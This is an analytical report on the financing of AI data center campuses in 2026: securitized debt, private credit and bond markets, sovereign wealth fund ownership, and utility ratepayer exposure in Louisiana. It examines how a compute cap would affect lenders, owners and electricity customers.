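Once a data center is finished and its tenants are paying, its owner can borrow against the rent. Securitization means pooling income from many assets and selling bonds repaid from that income. Bonds backed by mortgages on business property are called commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS). Those backed by other income, including data center rents, are called asset-backed securities (ABS).

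QTS, a data center operator that the investment firm Blackstone bought in 2021, has used these markets heavily. CommercialSearch's *Blackstone’s QTS to Close $3.5B Data Center Refi* reports that in one deal, eleven banks agreed to make and then sell a $3.5 billion CMBS loan on ten QTS data centers. The loan is interest-only, so QTS will owe the full $3.5 billion when it matures.

QTS's best-documented pool belongs to a vehicle called QTS Thunder. Its latest borrowing is a set of loans that works much like a securitization. In July, the rating agency KBRA (2026) rated $3.25 billion of these loans A+. Together with older debt, they bring the vehicle's borrowing to as much as $7.6 billion, secured on twelve data centers with a combined capacity of 493.5 megawatts.

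That works out at about $15.4 million of debt per megawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a campus without its chips costs $14 million per megawatt, so the debt may well exceed what the buildings cost. Lenders accept this because they are lending against the rent. All the tenants are large technology companies with investment-grade ratings, and their leases have an average of 15.2 years left. The tenants also own and maintain the servers, so the lenders aren't directly exposed to the falling value of chips.

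KBRA forecasts that income during the first lease terms will average 1.13 times the debt payments, after allowing for some tenant defaults and lower rents on renewal. That margin is still fairly thin, because a further fall in income of about 11.5 percent would leave only enough, on average, to cover the payments.

Most of the debt is interest-only, and KBRA says full repayment depends on tenants extending their leases. Some tenants can also end their leases early by paying fees that don't fully cover the debt tied to those buildings. KBRA lists technological change, weaker tenants and more tenant-friendly leases as reasons it might lower the rating. It does not discuss legal limits on computing in its announcement, but a limit that discouraged tenants from renewing would also put repayment at risk.

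Pooling spreads risk across buildings more than across tenants. In another QTS refinancing, an $870 million deal covering five data centers, one tenant accounts for 57 percent of the computing load, according to CRE Daily's *Blackstone's QTS to Refinance Five Data Centers for $870M*.

Developers of much larger campuses will eventually need this market, or something like it, to repay their construction loans, but it is still small for that purpose. In the first ten months of 2026, data center owners sold about $22 billion of ABS and CMBS, barely more than in the same period of 2025. The construction loan for the New Mexico campus alone is nearly that large.

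### Who ends up holding the debt

Banks that arrange loans and bonds often sell them to other investors so that they can lend again. The final holders are often managing other people's savings. PIMCO, for example, the largest original buyer of Hyperion's bonds, invests mainly on behalf of clients.

Life insurers and asset managers are the usual buyers of privately placed bonds (Treasury & Risk, 2026). A life insurer owes payments decades from now, so a bond backed by a 15-year lease suits it well. Some insurers have ties to the investment firms that arrange private credit, including Apollo, Ares and Blackstone.

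*Private Credit Markets* (Zou, 2026) reports that private credit funds get their money from pension funds, insurers, endowments and sovereign wealth funds. Bond funds buy many of the public junk bonds. Loans to companies with weak credit often go to collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which buy many loans and sell bonds backed by them. Zou reports that CLOs are the marginal buyers of roughly two-thirds of such loans in the United States. CoreWeave designed its May loan to be tradable, so CLOs are plausible holders.

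Banks remain exposed even when they sell the debt, because they also lend to private credit funds. Zou cites Federal Reserve data showing that the largest US banks had promised $95 billion in credit lines to private credit vehicles by late 2024, up from about $8 billion in 2013. The funds had drawn $56 billion of it.

These credit lines increase the losses of the fund's own investors. Suppose a fund raises $60 million from pension funds, borrows $40 million from a bank, and buys $100 million of loans. If the loans lose 20 percent of their value, the pension funds lose $20 million, a third of their investment. The bank loses money only if the loans fall in value by more than 60 percent.

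Some insurers could lose money on data center loans they don't own, because banks pay them to cover part of the loss if a borrower defaults. A survey by the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson found that some of these insurers had reached or nearly reached their limits for data centers several months before the autumn, 金融界 reported.

The available statistics are too broad to show how much each group has at stake in AI campuses. Zou puts private credit at nearly $2 trillion worldwide in mid-2024, but that includes lending to all sorts of companies. Zou's definition also excludes debt on real assets such as buildings, so it may leave out many data center loans. The Federal Reserve figures on bank credit lines don't show which funds lend to data centers, and they predate most of the borrowing described here.

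Regulators also have limited information about private credit. In a 2024 report summarized by Zou, the International Monetary Fund warned of outdated and subjective valuations and unclear links between the firms involved. According to Ad Valorem, the Federal Reserve Banks of Dallas and New York began a trial survey of private lenders on November 9, 2026, because they could see so little of the new lending. The two Reserve Banks expect to publish combined results in early 2027, which may not separate data centers from other borrowers.

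### The market's resistance in autumn 2026

Lenders' attitudes toward AI debt changed twice within a year. The data center developer Applied Digital paid 10 percent to borrow in November 2025 and 7 percent in June 2026, when it borrowed for a site that CoreWeave would use (Stan 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). By September borrowing costs were rising again.

| Month in 2026 | Borrower | Company using the site | Amount | Type | Yield |
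|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Cipher Digital | Amazon | $810 million | Junk | 6.25% |
| June | Applied Digital | CoreWeave | $1.59 billion | Junk | 7% |
| August | QTS | Microsoft | $3.9 billion | Investment grade | 7.23% |
| September | CleanSpark | Meta | $2.28 billion | Junk | 8.25% |

QTS paid a higher yield on an investment-grade bond in August than two weaker companies had paid on junk bonds in June. Investors ordered about $23 billion of the bonds, six times the amount on sale, according to 鲍 in *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍*. They wanted the bonds because the yield was so high.

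CleanSpark, another former bitcoin specialist, made a similar deal a month later for a data center it is building in Sandersville, Georgia. Davis Polk's *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement* describes the project's 20-year lease, which should bring in about $6.6 billion. The tenant is to start receiving space in late 2027.

CleanSpark (2026) announced $2.276 billion of senior secured bonds on September 18. The five-year bonds sold at 98.5 cents on the dollar to yield 8.25 percent, according to 东方财富网's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026). Orders came to about $10 billion. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* calls the terms "big concessions" and a sign that lenders were getting tougher on lower-rated borrowers.

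The closest comparison is with Cipher's bonds (Stanciuc, *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*, 2026). Cipher had a 15-year lease with Amazon and in June paid two percentage points less interest than CleanSpark. On CleanSpark's bonds, two points come to about $46 million a year, or about 14 percent of the roughly $330 million in average annual income it expects from its lease (The Energy Mag, *CleanSpark Signs $6.6B Data Center Lease, Puts Texas Portfolio Under Exclusivity*, 2026).

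CleanSpark also has to borrow again by 2031. Even if it received the full $330 million a year from October 2027, it would have earned only about $1.3 billion by the time the bonds matured, and interest would take more than half of that. It could repay perhaps a quarter of the debt from rent and would have to refinance the rest. Unlike CoreWeave, whose debt outlasts its contracts, CleanSpark has a contract that runs many years past its debt, but it still needs willing lenders when the bonds fall due. A cap imposed around 2031 could cut off that refinancing even if Meta were still paying its rent.

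QTS was less willing to pay the interest rate investors wanted. In October it tried to sell about $800 million of privately placed notes through QTS Thunder, the vehicle whose loans had received an A+ rating in July. By mid-November it had cut the offering to about $300 million. Some investors thought the rate too low, while others already held so much QTS debt that they were near their limits, according to 金融界's *AI融资热潮下的冷信号* (2026). Blackstone refused to raise the rate much because investors would have used the new rate as a benchmark for its other companies' debt.

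Only $100 million of the final amount was in seven-year notes. The other $200 million was a five-year bank loan that had yet to be priced, as 金融界's *黑石旗下QTS私募融资缩水60% 仅完成约3亿美元* (2026) reports. The original sale was supposed to replace existing five-year bank debt with notes lasting 7 to 15 years, so most of that debt stayed with banks.

Something similar had happened in July. KBRA (2026) gave a preliminary rating to up to $3.6 billion of QTS Thunder debt, including new notes, but the final deal two weeks later consisted entirely of loans. QTS may simply have preferred loans in July. In November, however, the banks were left holding debt that QTS had meant to place with longer-term investors.

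Banks can also lend only so much to one sector. A lending executive at a large European bank said that the bank had nearly reached its limit for the sector, and that selling a loan or passing on its risk could take five months. Until a bank does one or the other, it can lend less to the next campus.

Many lenders wanted higher interest rates and also objected to clauses that let customers leave when a project is late. Some wanted stronger guarantees. 金融界 reported that the investment firm KKR was avoiding data centers in remote places because they would be hard to reuse after the lease ended, and that its rival Carlyle had turned down several recent deals. Hyperion, in rural Louisiana, is the kind of site KKR was worried about, although its bondholders have Meta's guarantee.

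The strain reached strong borrowers as well as weak ones. Yields on the highest-rated data center bonds rose from under 5 percent at the start of 2026 to nearly 7 percent in October, according to Carolyn Campbell, a strategist at Morgan Stanley. Part of the rise reflects higher interest rates generally. But *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the cost of insuring against a default by Meta or Nvidia also reached a record, and that Alphabet had to offer buyers a large concession in August.

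Most investors in these stronger companies did not expect defaults. Portfolio managers told Reuters that they worried about how much more debt was coming and how much they already owned. In September they were still bidding eagerly for the bonds of drug companies and insurers, so the shortage of buyers was specific to AI.

Investors demanded much higher yields from weaker borrowers. The yield on CoreWeave's June bonds rose from 9.675 percent at issue to about 15 percent by mid-October. The average for all junk debt was 8.41 percent, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). At least 18 data center financings were yielding 10 percent or more. Volta Infrastructure, another neocloud, had to pay more than 11 percent on a $5 billion loan.

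Higher interest alone is unlikely to stop construction of a campus with a rich tenant. If the owner of a one-gigawatt site borrows $12 billion for the buildings, two extra percentage points of interest add $240 million a year, less than 3 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the site's total yearly cost. A developer that has already agreed to a fixed rent can absorb much less of the increase, and one that can't find enough buyers for its debt at an acceptable rate may not be able to build.

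Money was still available in early December. TeraWulf was preparing to sell $5 billion of junk bonds for Kentucky data centers linked to the AI company Anthropic, according to The News International's *AI data center developer TeraWulf announces high-yield debt sale* (2026). The sale would be almost four times the amount TeraWulf's Abernathy venture had borrowed a year earlier.

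## Sovereign wealth funds and infrastructure funds as owners

Lenders to a campus rely on its owners to absorb losses first. Funds managed by Blue Owl and BlackRock are the main owners of Meta's two campuses. Other large owners include infrastructure funds, which buy long-lived assets such as airports and power lines for pension funds and other institutions, and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money. Some states with sovereign wealth funds are building gigawatt campuses at home, and a worldwide compute cap would need their governments' agreement.

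BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX founded one of the largest buyers, the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP). It aims to raise $30 billion of equity and, with borrowing, invest up to $100 billion. At that ratio, a 30 percent rise in the value of its assets would double the owners' money, and a 30 percent fall would wipe it out. Owners also wait longer than lenders for their returns, and often make most of their profit only when they sell.

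### Funds that have to sell

AIP's first purchase was Aligned Data Centers, a Dallas-based developer. Funds managed by Macquarie, an Australian financial group, had owned Aligned since 2018, when it had two facilities and 85 megawatts of capacity, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Completed US$40 Billion Sale of Aligned Data Centers* (2026). The funds sold the whole company to AIP, MGX and BlackRock's infrastructure business, Global Infrastructure Partners, on July 21, 2026. By then Aligned had 51 campuses and more than 6.4 gigawatts of capacity running or planned, according to the company's announcement (Aligned Data Centers, 2026).

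The sale valued Aligned at about $40 billion, including its debts. Building 6.4 gigawatts from scratch would cost roughly $70 billion to $90 billion excluding chips, based on prices from Groww and Epoch AI. Much of the capacity is therefore probably unbuilt, and the buyers were paying partly for the chance to build it. They committed another $5 billion for expansion. A construction halt would hurt them even if every existing tenant kept paying rent.

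Infrastructure funds often have a fixed life of around ten years, after which the manager has to return the investors' money. The manager therefore needs a buyer for each stake, and buyers will pay less if a compute cap limits what the business can earn later. Suppose a fund pays $1 billion for a stake in a developer and plans to sell it for $2.5 billion after eight years. This invented example leaves out any rent the fund collects before the sale.

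| What happens | Sale price | Years held | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan works | $2.5B | 8 | 12.1% |
| A halt delays the sale | $2.5B | 11 | 8.7% |
| A cap lowers the price by 30 percent | $1.75B | 8 | 7.2% |

A state fund with no deadline to sell could keep the stake, collect the rent and wait for a better price or a change in the law. In *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (2026), David Yu, a finance scholar at New York University, argues that this patience is the advantage of state money in infrastructure, where investors take on risk early and wait a long time for returns.

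### What state investors have paid for

The Aligned purchase is the clearest case of state investors completing a deal. MGX bought a stake directly and is also a founder of AIP. AIP's anchor investors include the Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, according to Kirkland & Ellis (2025). Milbank advised Wren House, the Kuwaiti authority's infrastructure arm, on the purchase (Milbank, 2026). The buyers' announcement doesn't give the size of each stake.

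MGX's role in Stargate is much less certain. The OECD's entry on *The Stargate Project* (2026) lists MGX as one of four initial equity funders of a $500 billion plan launched in January 2025. But months after the launch there was still no binding agreement with MGX, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder.

More than a year after its launch, the Stargate joint venture had no staff and wasn't developing any data centers, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI made separate deals with Oracle and SoftBank instead. The sites went ahead, but being named as a funder of the original venture didn't give MGX a share in any of them.

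MGX owns shares in OpenAI and co-led its $122 billion funding round. It has also invested in xAI and Anthropic, and its Anthropic stake showed an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on November 19 (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). A limit on training runs could immediately cut the value of these shares, whereas a campus owner would lose money only if the tenant paid less rent, left, or became less likely to renew.

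MGX's first fund closed with $49 billion in commitments, which are promises to pay when the manager asks. Its backers come from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*). MGX planned to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 卜 in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*. At $10 billion a year, the fund would last about five years.

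Several other state investments are at an earlier stage:

- **Kuwait:** In June 2026 the Kuwait Investment Authority joined Nvidia, KKR and the power company Vistra in launching Helix Digital Infrastructure. The backers together committed more than $10 billion, according to TradeArabia's *Kuwait fund joins NVIDIA, KKR and Vistra to launch $10bn AI infrastructure* (2026).
- **Qatar:** A joint venture between the Qatari company Qai and the investment firm Brookfield is to provide capital for a data center of more than a gigawatt at Drax power station in northern England, as MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026) reported in November.
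- **Saudi Arabia:** Humain, an AI company owned by the state's Public Investment Fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts. In September it was preparing to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

Humain's $2.5 billion would pay for about 180 megawatts of buildings at the price Epoch AI gives. If Humain used the money as equity and borrowed in the same proportion as AIP, it could build about 600 megawatts, a tenth of its plan.

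Official totals can be even harder to interpret. The US government's July 2026 rule on chip exports to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) values Emirati direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, about twenty times the size of MGX's fund. The total covers many industries and probably includes money the UAE has promised but not yet paid.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The most advanced test of state ownership is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), the Emirati AI company G42 reportedly owns and funds the campus, while American companies are expected to run the main AI systems. The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, costs $30 billion.

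Construction began in 2025. In late October 2026, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The other four gigawatts are much less certain. Emirati officials began revising the plan after Iran attacked targets across the Gulf, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The report indicates that they will probably spread the later phases across the country. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

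The UAE, which is trying to depend less on oil, wants more from the campus than rent. Yu points out that a state fund can seek a financial return, a domestic industry and a strategic relationship from one deal. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business.

The campus also gives the UAE a way to obtain American chips, which it can't buy freely. In return for access, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. On July 10, 2026, the US government let Emirati government agencies and approved companies receive advanced chips without individual licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) linked the decision to the UAE's promise to match its AI spending at home with investments in the United States.

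The war has shown how much risk the UAE will accept for these aims. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the country in March, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Many commercial insurance policies exclude damage from armed conflict, so an owner may have to bear the loss or pay for separate cover.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models returns on a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. Without accounting for the war, the paper ranks the UAE first. It then assumes a long conflict that delays construction by a year, raises building costs by 20 percent and adds a yearly insurance premium of 1 percent of the capital cost. The UAE falls to sixth, with returns 7.8 percent below those in the United States. On a $30 billion campus, the insurance premium would be $300 million a year.

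The UAE kept building anyway, and officials have considered adding missile interceptors and putting some data centers underground or inside mountains. A private owner might also have finished a half-built campus but could not have ordered air defenses for it.

In the same model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt US data center about $550 million over its life, so a one-year pause might cost the owner of a gigawatt campus around $5.5 billion. The UAE could probably absorb that loss. It would have more reason to fight a cap that ended its hopes for an AI industry, and whether a cap would do that depends heavily on what it limits.

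Under a cap on training runs, G42 could still sell services based on existing models, so the export business would survive. Campuses that American tenants wanted mainly for training would earn less.

The UAE already has a military reason to build several smaller sites, which would also fit more easily under a facility cap. They would lose that advantage if the law counted connected sites under common control as one, as Senator Sanders's bill does.

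Freezing the total stock of chips at current levels would be the worst outcome for a state with large plans but few chips. The United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and a freeze would preserve that lead. The UAE would almost certainly ask for an allowance to keep growing.

### When the owner is also asked to sign

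Private funds can lobby against a treaty that caps compute, but a government that invests through a sovereign wealth fund can refuse to sign it. In the UAE, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42 and chairs MGX, so losses from a cap would matter directly to someone who helps set the country's security policy.

But this arrangement could also make a deal easier. A government can accept weapons, security guarantees or better trade terms as compensation for lower profits from a campus. A manager investing pension money needs a financial return for its investors, so it would have to seek cash or an exemption, or sue. The UAE could also negotiate for all of its state-owned sites at once.

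The UAE has made bargains like this before. According to Chavez, G42 removed equipment from China's Huawei and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies around the time of a 2024 agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and the US government later approved chip exports to a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE. The July 2026 rule combined chips with military goods, satellites and civil nuclear power technology.

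These bargains are weaker evidence than they seem, because in each of them the UAE gave up something else to get more computing power, whereas a cap would require it to give up computing power. The UAE is clearly willing to trade one interest for another, but it might demand a great deal in return for giving up this one.

MGX's fund also includes money from pension funds around the world, and Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside money on this scale, according to 卜. If the UAE accepted a cap in exchange for a defense agreement, these outside investors would share the financial losses but not the main benefit. They could press MGX to resist the cap, or at least to ask for cash.

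The UAE also couldn't easily hold out against a cap that Washington supported. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) ends the license-free approval for G42 and its subsidiary Core42 on April 6, 2027 unless the US government gives further notice. Under the rule, the two companies are expected to become American by that date or apply again. Washington could refuse new chips to a campus outside the treaty, and the site would fall behind as its chips aged.

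China is the obvious alternative supplier, and Chavez warns that its chips are improving quickly. But if the UAE turned to China, it would break the promises that gave it access to American technology. A cap might also be easier to check in the Gulf than in some other places, because Chavez expected export licenses to require usage logs, audits and US inspection rights.

This leverage is useful only if the US government wants a cap, and the government may become an investor too. By July 2026, OpenAI had reportedly suggested giving it a 5 percent stake (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The government might also take 5 percent of other AI developers. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

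The OpenAI stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so losing the whole stake would cost it less than 1 percent of that. The money alone is unlikely to decide US policy on a cap, but officials who had promoted the investment might be reluctant to support a law that reduced its value.

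## Utilities, their customers and host governments

Louisiana households could lose money on Meta's Hyperion campus, even though the state has not invested in it the way Abu Dhabi has in its own campus. Entergy Louisiana, the state's largest electric utility, is building three gas-fired power plants for Meta and wants to build seven more. A utility recovers the cost of its plants from its customers, and Meta's contracts may end before these plants are paid off, which could leave other customers to cover the rest.

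### How a regulated utility earns its profit

A regulated utility is usually the only company allowed to sell electricity in its area, so a public body sets its prices to cover its costs plus a profit on what it has built. For Entergy Louisiana, that body is the Louisiana Public Service Commission, which has five elected members.

The profit comes from the rate base, the investment in plants and lines that customers have not yet paid off. Shareholders supply part of that money and lenders supply the rest. The commission allows a set return on the shareholders' part:

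yearly profit = rate base × equity share × allowed return on equity

Entergy's *E-LA annual FRP filing* gives an equity share of 50.91 percent and an allowed return of 9.7 percent, the middle of a range from 9.3 to 10.1 percent. For $1 billion of new plant, the first year's profit is:

$1 billion × 0.5091 × 0.097 = $49.4 million

Customers also pay at least $20 million in interest that year and, if the plant lasts 30 years, about $33 million in depreciation, which gradually repays the original cost. They pay for taxes, fuel and running costs as well. Depreciation shrinks the rate base, so the profit falls each year, but it totals about $765 million over 30 years.

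A utility normally earns no profit on fuel, so the main way to earn more is to build more. Entergy Louisiana's rate base was $16.7 billion in the filing. Its latest projects for Meta would cost about $15 billion, which would nearly double the rate base if Meta contributed nothing up front. Its parent company, Entergy, raised its four-year spending plan from $43 billion to $57 billion in April 2026, according to Energy Connects' *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion*.

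### The first three plants

Entergy applied in October 2024 to build three power plants with a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts. Two are under construction beside the campus, at a site called Franklin Farms, and should start running in 2028. Entergy told investors in its annual report that the third should follow in 2029 at an existing power station in Killona. The company estimated that the first two would together cost about $2.4 billion, and that the third would cost about as much as each of them. A new high-voltage line would add $546 million.

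The commission approved the project in August 2025, after Entergy settled with the commission's staff and three other parties. It voted before the judge hearing the case had made a recommendation, according to *Louisiana Regulators Rush Approval of Entergy, Meta Gas-Powered Data Center Plan* by the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a Louisiana consumer group that opposed the plan.

S&P Global reported that a group of about 28 industrial companies, including Dow, ExxonMobil and Shell, had also warned of "unprecedented risk" to existing customers. Factories and refineries use a lot of electricity, so they would pay a large part of any costs that Meta left unpaid.

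Meta's first contract runs for 15 years, about half the plants' expected life. If the plants depreciate evenly over 30 years, about half their cost will still be outstanding when that contract ends. *Entergy Doesn’t Want Louisianans to Know*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes Entergy as saying that Meta will pay a "substantial portion" of the plants' cost only if it signs for another 15 years. The Union, a science advocacy group, fought the project alongside the Alliance.

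That cost is also growing. The estimate for the whole first project rose from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion in May 2026, according to *Meta Hides Data Center Info* (2026) by the Union's analyst Paul Arbaje. In November, Hawkins reported in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* (2026) that one of the plants was over its original budget.

An overrun doesn't necessarily hurt the utility. If the commission accepts the extra $500 million as reasonable, Entergy can add it to the rate base and earn about $25 million on it in the first year. But regulators can refuse to let a utility recover money it spent badly, and then shareholders take the loss.

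### Seven more plants on a fast track

In March 2026 Entergy announced a second agreement with Meta, for an expansion next to the original campus. The main projects now before the commission, as Arbaje lists them, are:

| Project | Size | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four gas plants in Richland Parish | 3,016 megawatts | $7.1B |
| Three gas plants in Pointe Coupee Parish | 2,262 megawatts | $5.8B |
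| Two battery sites | 400 megawatts | $0.7B |
| Transmission line and switching station | About 150 miles | $1.5B |
| Total | | $15.1B |

The full plan also includes a third battery site and more than 250 miles of new lines, according to Mckendry (2026), *Two hearings stand between Meta and its power buildout*. The new gas plants would cost about $2.4 million per megawatt, roughly 55 percent more than Entergy's estimate for the two at Franklin Farms.

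Entergy is using a new procedure called the Lightning Initiative. In April the commission voted 4 to 1 to let the application proceed on a shortened timetable without a judge's formal recommendation, according to Development Docket's *Louisiana Regulators Vote 4-1* (2026). Arbaje adds that Entergy is exempt from the usual requirement to prove that its plan is the cheapest way to supply Meta. The commission therefore has less evidence on whether all seven plants are necessary.

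Meta has not joined the case as a party, so opponents couldn't question it directly. They obtained a subpoena requiring Meta to document its investment, the permanent jobs it would create and the electricity it would need. A judge upheld the subpoena on August 4, but the commission overruled the judge 3 to 1 eight days later (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). The Union and the Alliance appealed to a state court in September (Arbaje, 2026, *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta*).

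The commission's independence is also in question. The day before the subpoena vote, *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that an Entergy executive had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions, including one that supported Meta.

The commission had not approved the seven plants as of December 5, 2026, and plans to vote on them on December 16. On December 2, opponents asked a judge to stop the vote, arguing that the commission had adopted the fast track without telling the public (Hawkins 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

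### Who pays when the contract ends

Entergy argues that the two agreements will leave its other customers better off. It expects those customers to receive about $2.65 billion in benefits and Meta to pay its full cost of service, according to Shreveport-Bossier Journal's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement* (2026).

The second contract lasts 20 years and sets minimum charges that Meta owes however little electricity it uses. These charges cover each year's share of the capital cost, the return to Entergy's shareholders and lenders, fixed operating costs, taxes and insurance. Entergy calculates $30.4 billion of revenue and $28.5 billion of costs over those 20 years, which would leave other customers $1.9 billion better off, or $991 million if Meta doesn't renew.

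The Union and the Alliance reply that Meta could leave before the plants are paid off. The contract starts in 2028, but most of the plants won't open until 2030 or 2031. The Richland plants would be about 90 percent paid off when the contract ends in 2048, with $0.7 billion still unpaid. Entergy would spread the cost of the Pointe Coupee plants over 32 years. If they open in 2031, 15 years of payments, or $2.7 billion, would remain in 2048.

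The total is $3.4 billion, which matches Arbaje's estimate. That estimate is based on Entergy's statement that the plants and batteries would be about 75 percent depreciated by then. Entergy Louisiana has roughly 1.1 million customers, so the average is about $3,100 per customer, although a refinery would pay far more than a household.

Customers wouldn't necessarily lose money. They would be paying about $0.6 million per megawatt for working power plants, a quarter of what new ones cost today. That could be a bargain if Louisiana needs the electricity in 2048. Entergy makes a similar argument, saying the plants would supply all of its customers and sell into the regional market.

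The risk is greater if Meta leaves early. If it left in 2036, about $9.9 billion of the seven plants' cost would be outstanding, assuming even depreciation and the same opening dates. Entergy says its first contract with Meta includes termination payments to protect other customers. But the second contains what Arbaje calls a loophole, under which Entergy could ask to keep the plants as "retained generators" and charge customers for the remaining cost. According to expert testimony for the two groups, customers would then seem to bear all the financial risk. Entergy would have good reason to ask, since it would keep earning its allowed return.

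The projected benefit is also small compared with the costs. If Meta doesn't renew, a 3.5 percent rise in costs would eliminate it, and Arbaje notes that the first project's capital costs have already risen by nearly 12 percent. Comparing those percentages somewhat overstates the risk, because construction is only part of the $28.5 billion and Meta's minimum charge includes capital costs, so Meta might pay for much of an overrun. But if its payments didn't rise, a 12 percent overrun on $15.1 billion would cost $1.8 billion, which is almost the whole projected benefit even if Meta renews.

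Fuel is a weaker point in Entergy's case. The minimum charge excludes it, and Entergy recovers fuel costs from all customers according to how much electricity they use. Some of these costs are fixed. Entergy would reserve pipeline capacity whether or not it needed the gas, and it counts major maintenance as a fuel cost, at about $10.3 million a year for each plant, or $72 million for seven plants. If Meta used much less electricity than it had forecast, other customers would pay more of these fixed costs, even if Meta paid its minimum charge in full.

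More gas plants could also raise the price of gas, and this risk would remain even if Meta stayed for the full 20 years. *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) lists it along with the cost of new pipelines. The paper comes from IEEFA, an energy research institute that is generally critical of new fossil fuel projects.

Meta's financing of Hyperion has added to the dispute. Earthjustice, the environmental law group that represents the Union and the Alliance, contrasts Meta's right to leave the campus after four years with the 30-year life of the first plants. This somewhat overstates the risk, because Meta's electricity contract is separate from its lease, and leaving the buildings in 2033 wouldn't automatically end its obligation to pay for power.

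However, the original electricity customer is a Meta subsidiary, so other customers need to know whether Meta itself would pay if the subsidiary couldn't. In January 2026 opponents asked the commission to investigate whether Hyperion's new financial structure had weakened these protections. The commission declined, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*.

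### Minimum payments and exit fees elsewhere

Louisiana's protections are in contracts that Entergy negotiated with Meta, and parts of them are confidential. Some other states use a large-load tariff, a public set of prices and terms for every customer above a certain size. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered the utility AEP Ohio to adopt one for new data centers above 25 megawatts. These customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including a four-year build-up, and a data center that cancels its project owes an exit fee.

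If a campus signs up for 1,000 megawatts but uses only 300 after a new limit on AI training, it still pays for 850 under Ohio's rule. If it paid only for what it used, other customers might have to cover the cost of grid equipment built for the other 700 megawatts. The minimum payment reduces their exposure to 150 megawatts and leaves the tenant paying for the remaining 550.

Ohio's utilities generally don't own power plants, so the main risk to AEP Ohio's customers is having to pay for wires and substations. Twelve years of minimum payments would cover a much smaller share of the cost of a gas plant that takes 32 years to pay off. Meta's 20-year contract is longer than Ohio requires, but its weak points are the balance left unpaid at the end, the retained-generator clause and the fuel costs.

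Other Entergy companies have agreed to different kinds of protection. Entergy Mississippi's contracts with Amazon cover the utility's added investment costs if Amazon leaves early. In Arkansas, Google agreed to make upfront payments. Upfront payments protect customers best, because the utility already has the money if the tenant goes bankrupt or a new law closes the site.

### How a finished plant changes customers' interests

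Entergy's customers can still avoid the risk if the seven plants are stopped before they are built. A compute cap that halted the campus's expansion this year would spare customers most of a $15.1 billion commitment. Entergy's shareholders would give up an estimated $8 billion in profit over 20 years, by Arbaje's figures. The profit formula gives $8 billion to $10 billion, depending on how quickly the plants depreciate.

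Once the plants are built, the same customers would have a reason to want Meta to stay, because its departure could leave them and other customers to pay $9.9 billion. A household that opposed the plants in 2026 could therefore oppose a law closing the campus in 2036. Customers would care less about how much computing Meta does than about whether the law releases Meta from its minimum charges. A cap on training runs that left the contract in force would do customers limited harm, mostly through fuel costs.

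Entergy has a reason to want the campus running, at first because it profits from building the plants, and later because Meta's payments spare it from asking elected commissioners to charge households for plants built for someone else. The commissioners might refuse, or make shareholders bear part of the loss, as the Union recommends. The retained-generator clause makes that less likely, so Entergy probably has more to lose from a cap that stops future plants than from one that idles existing ones.

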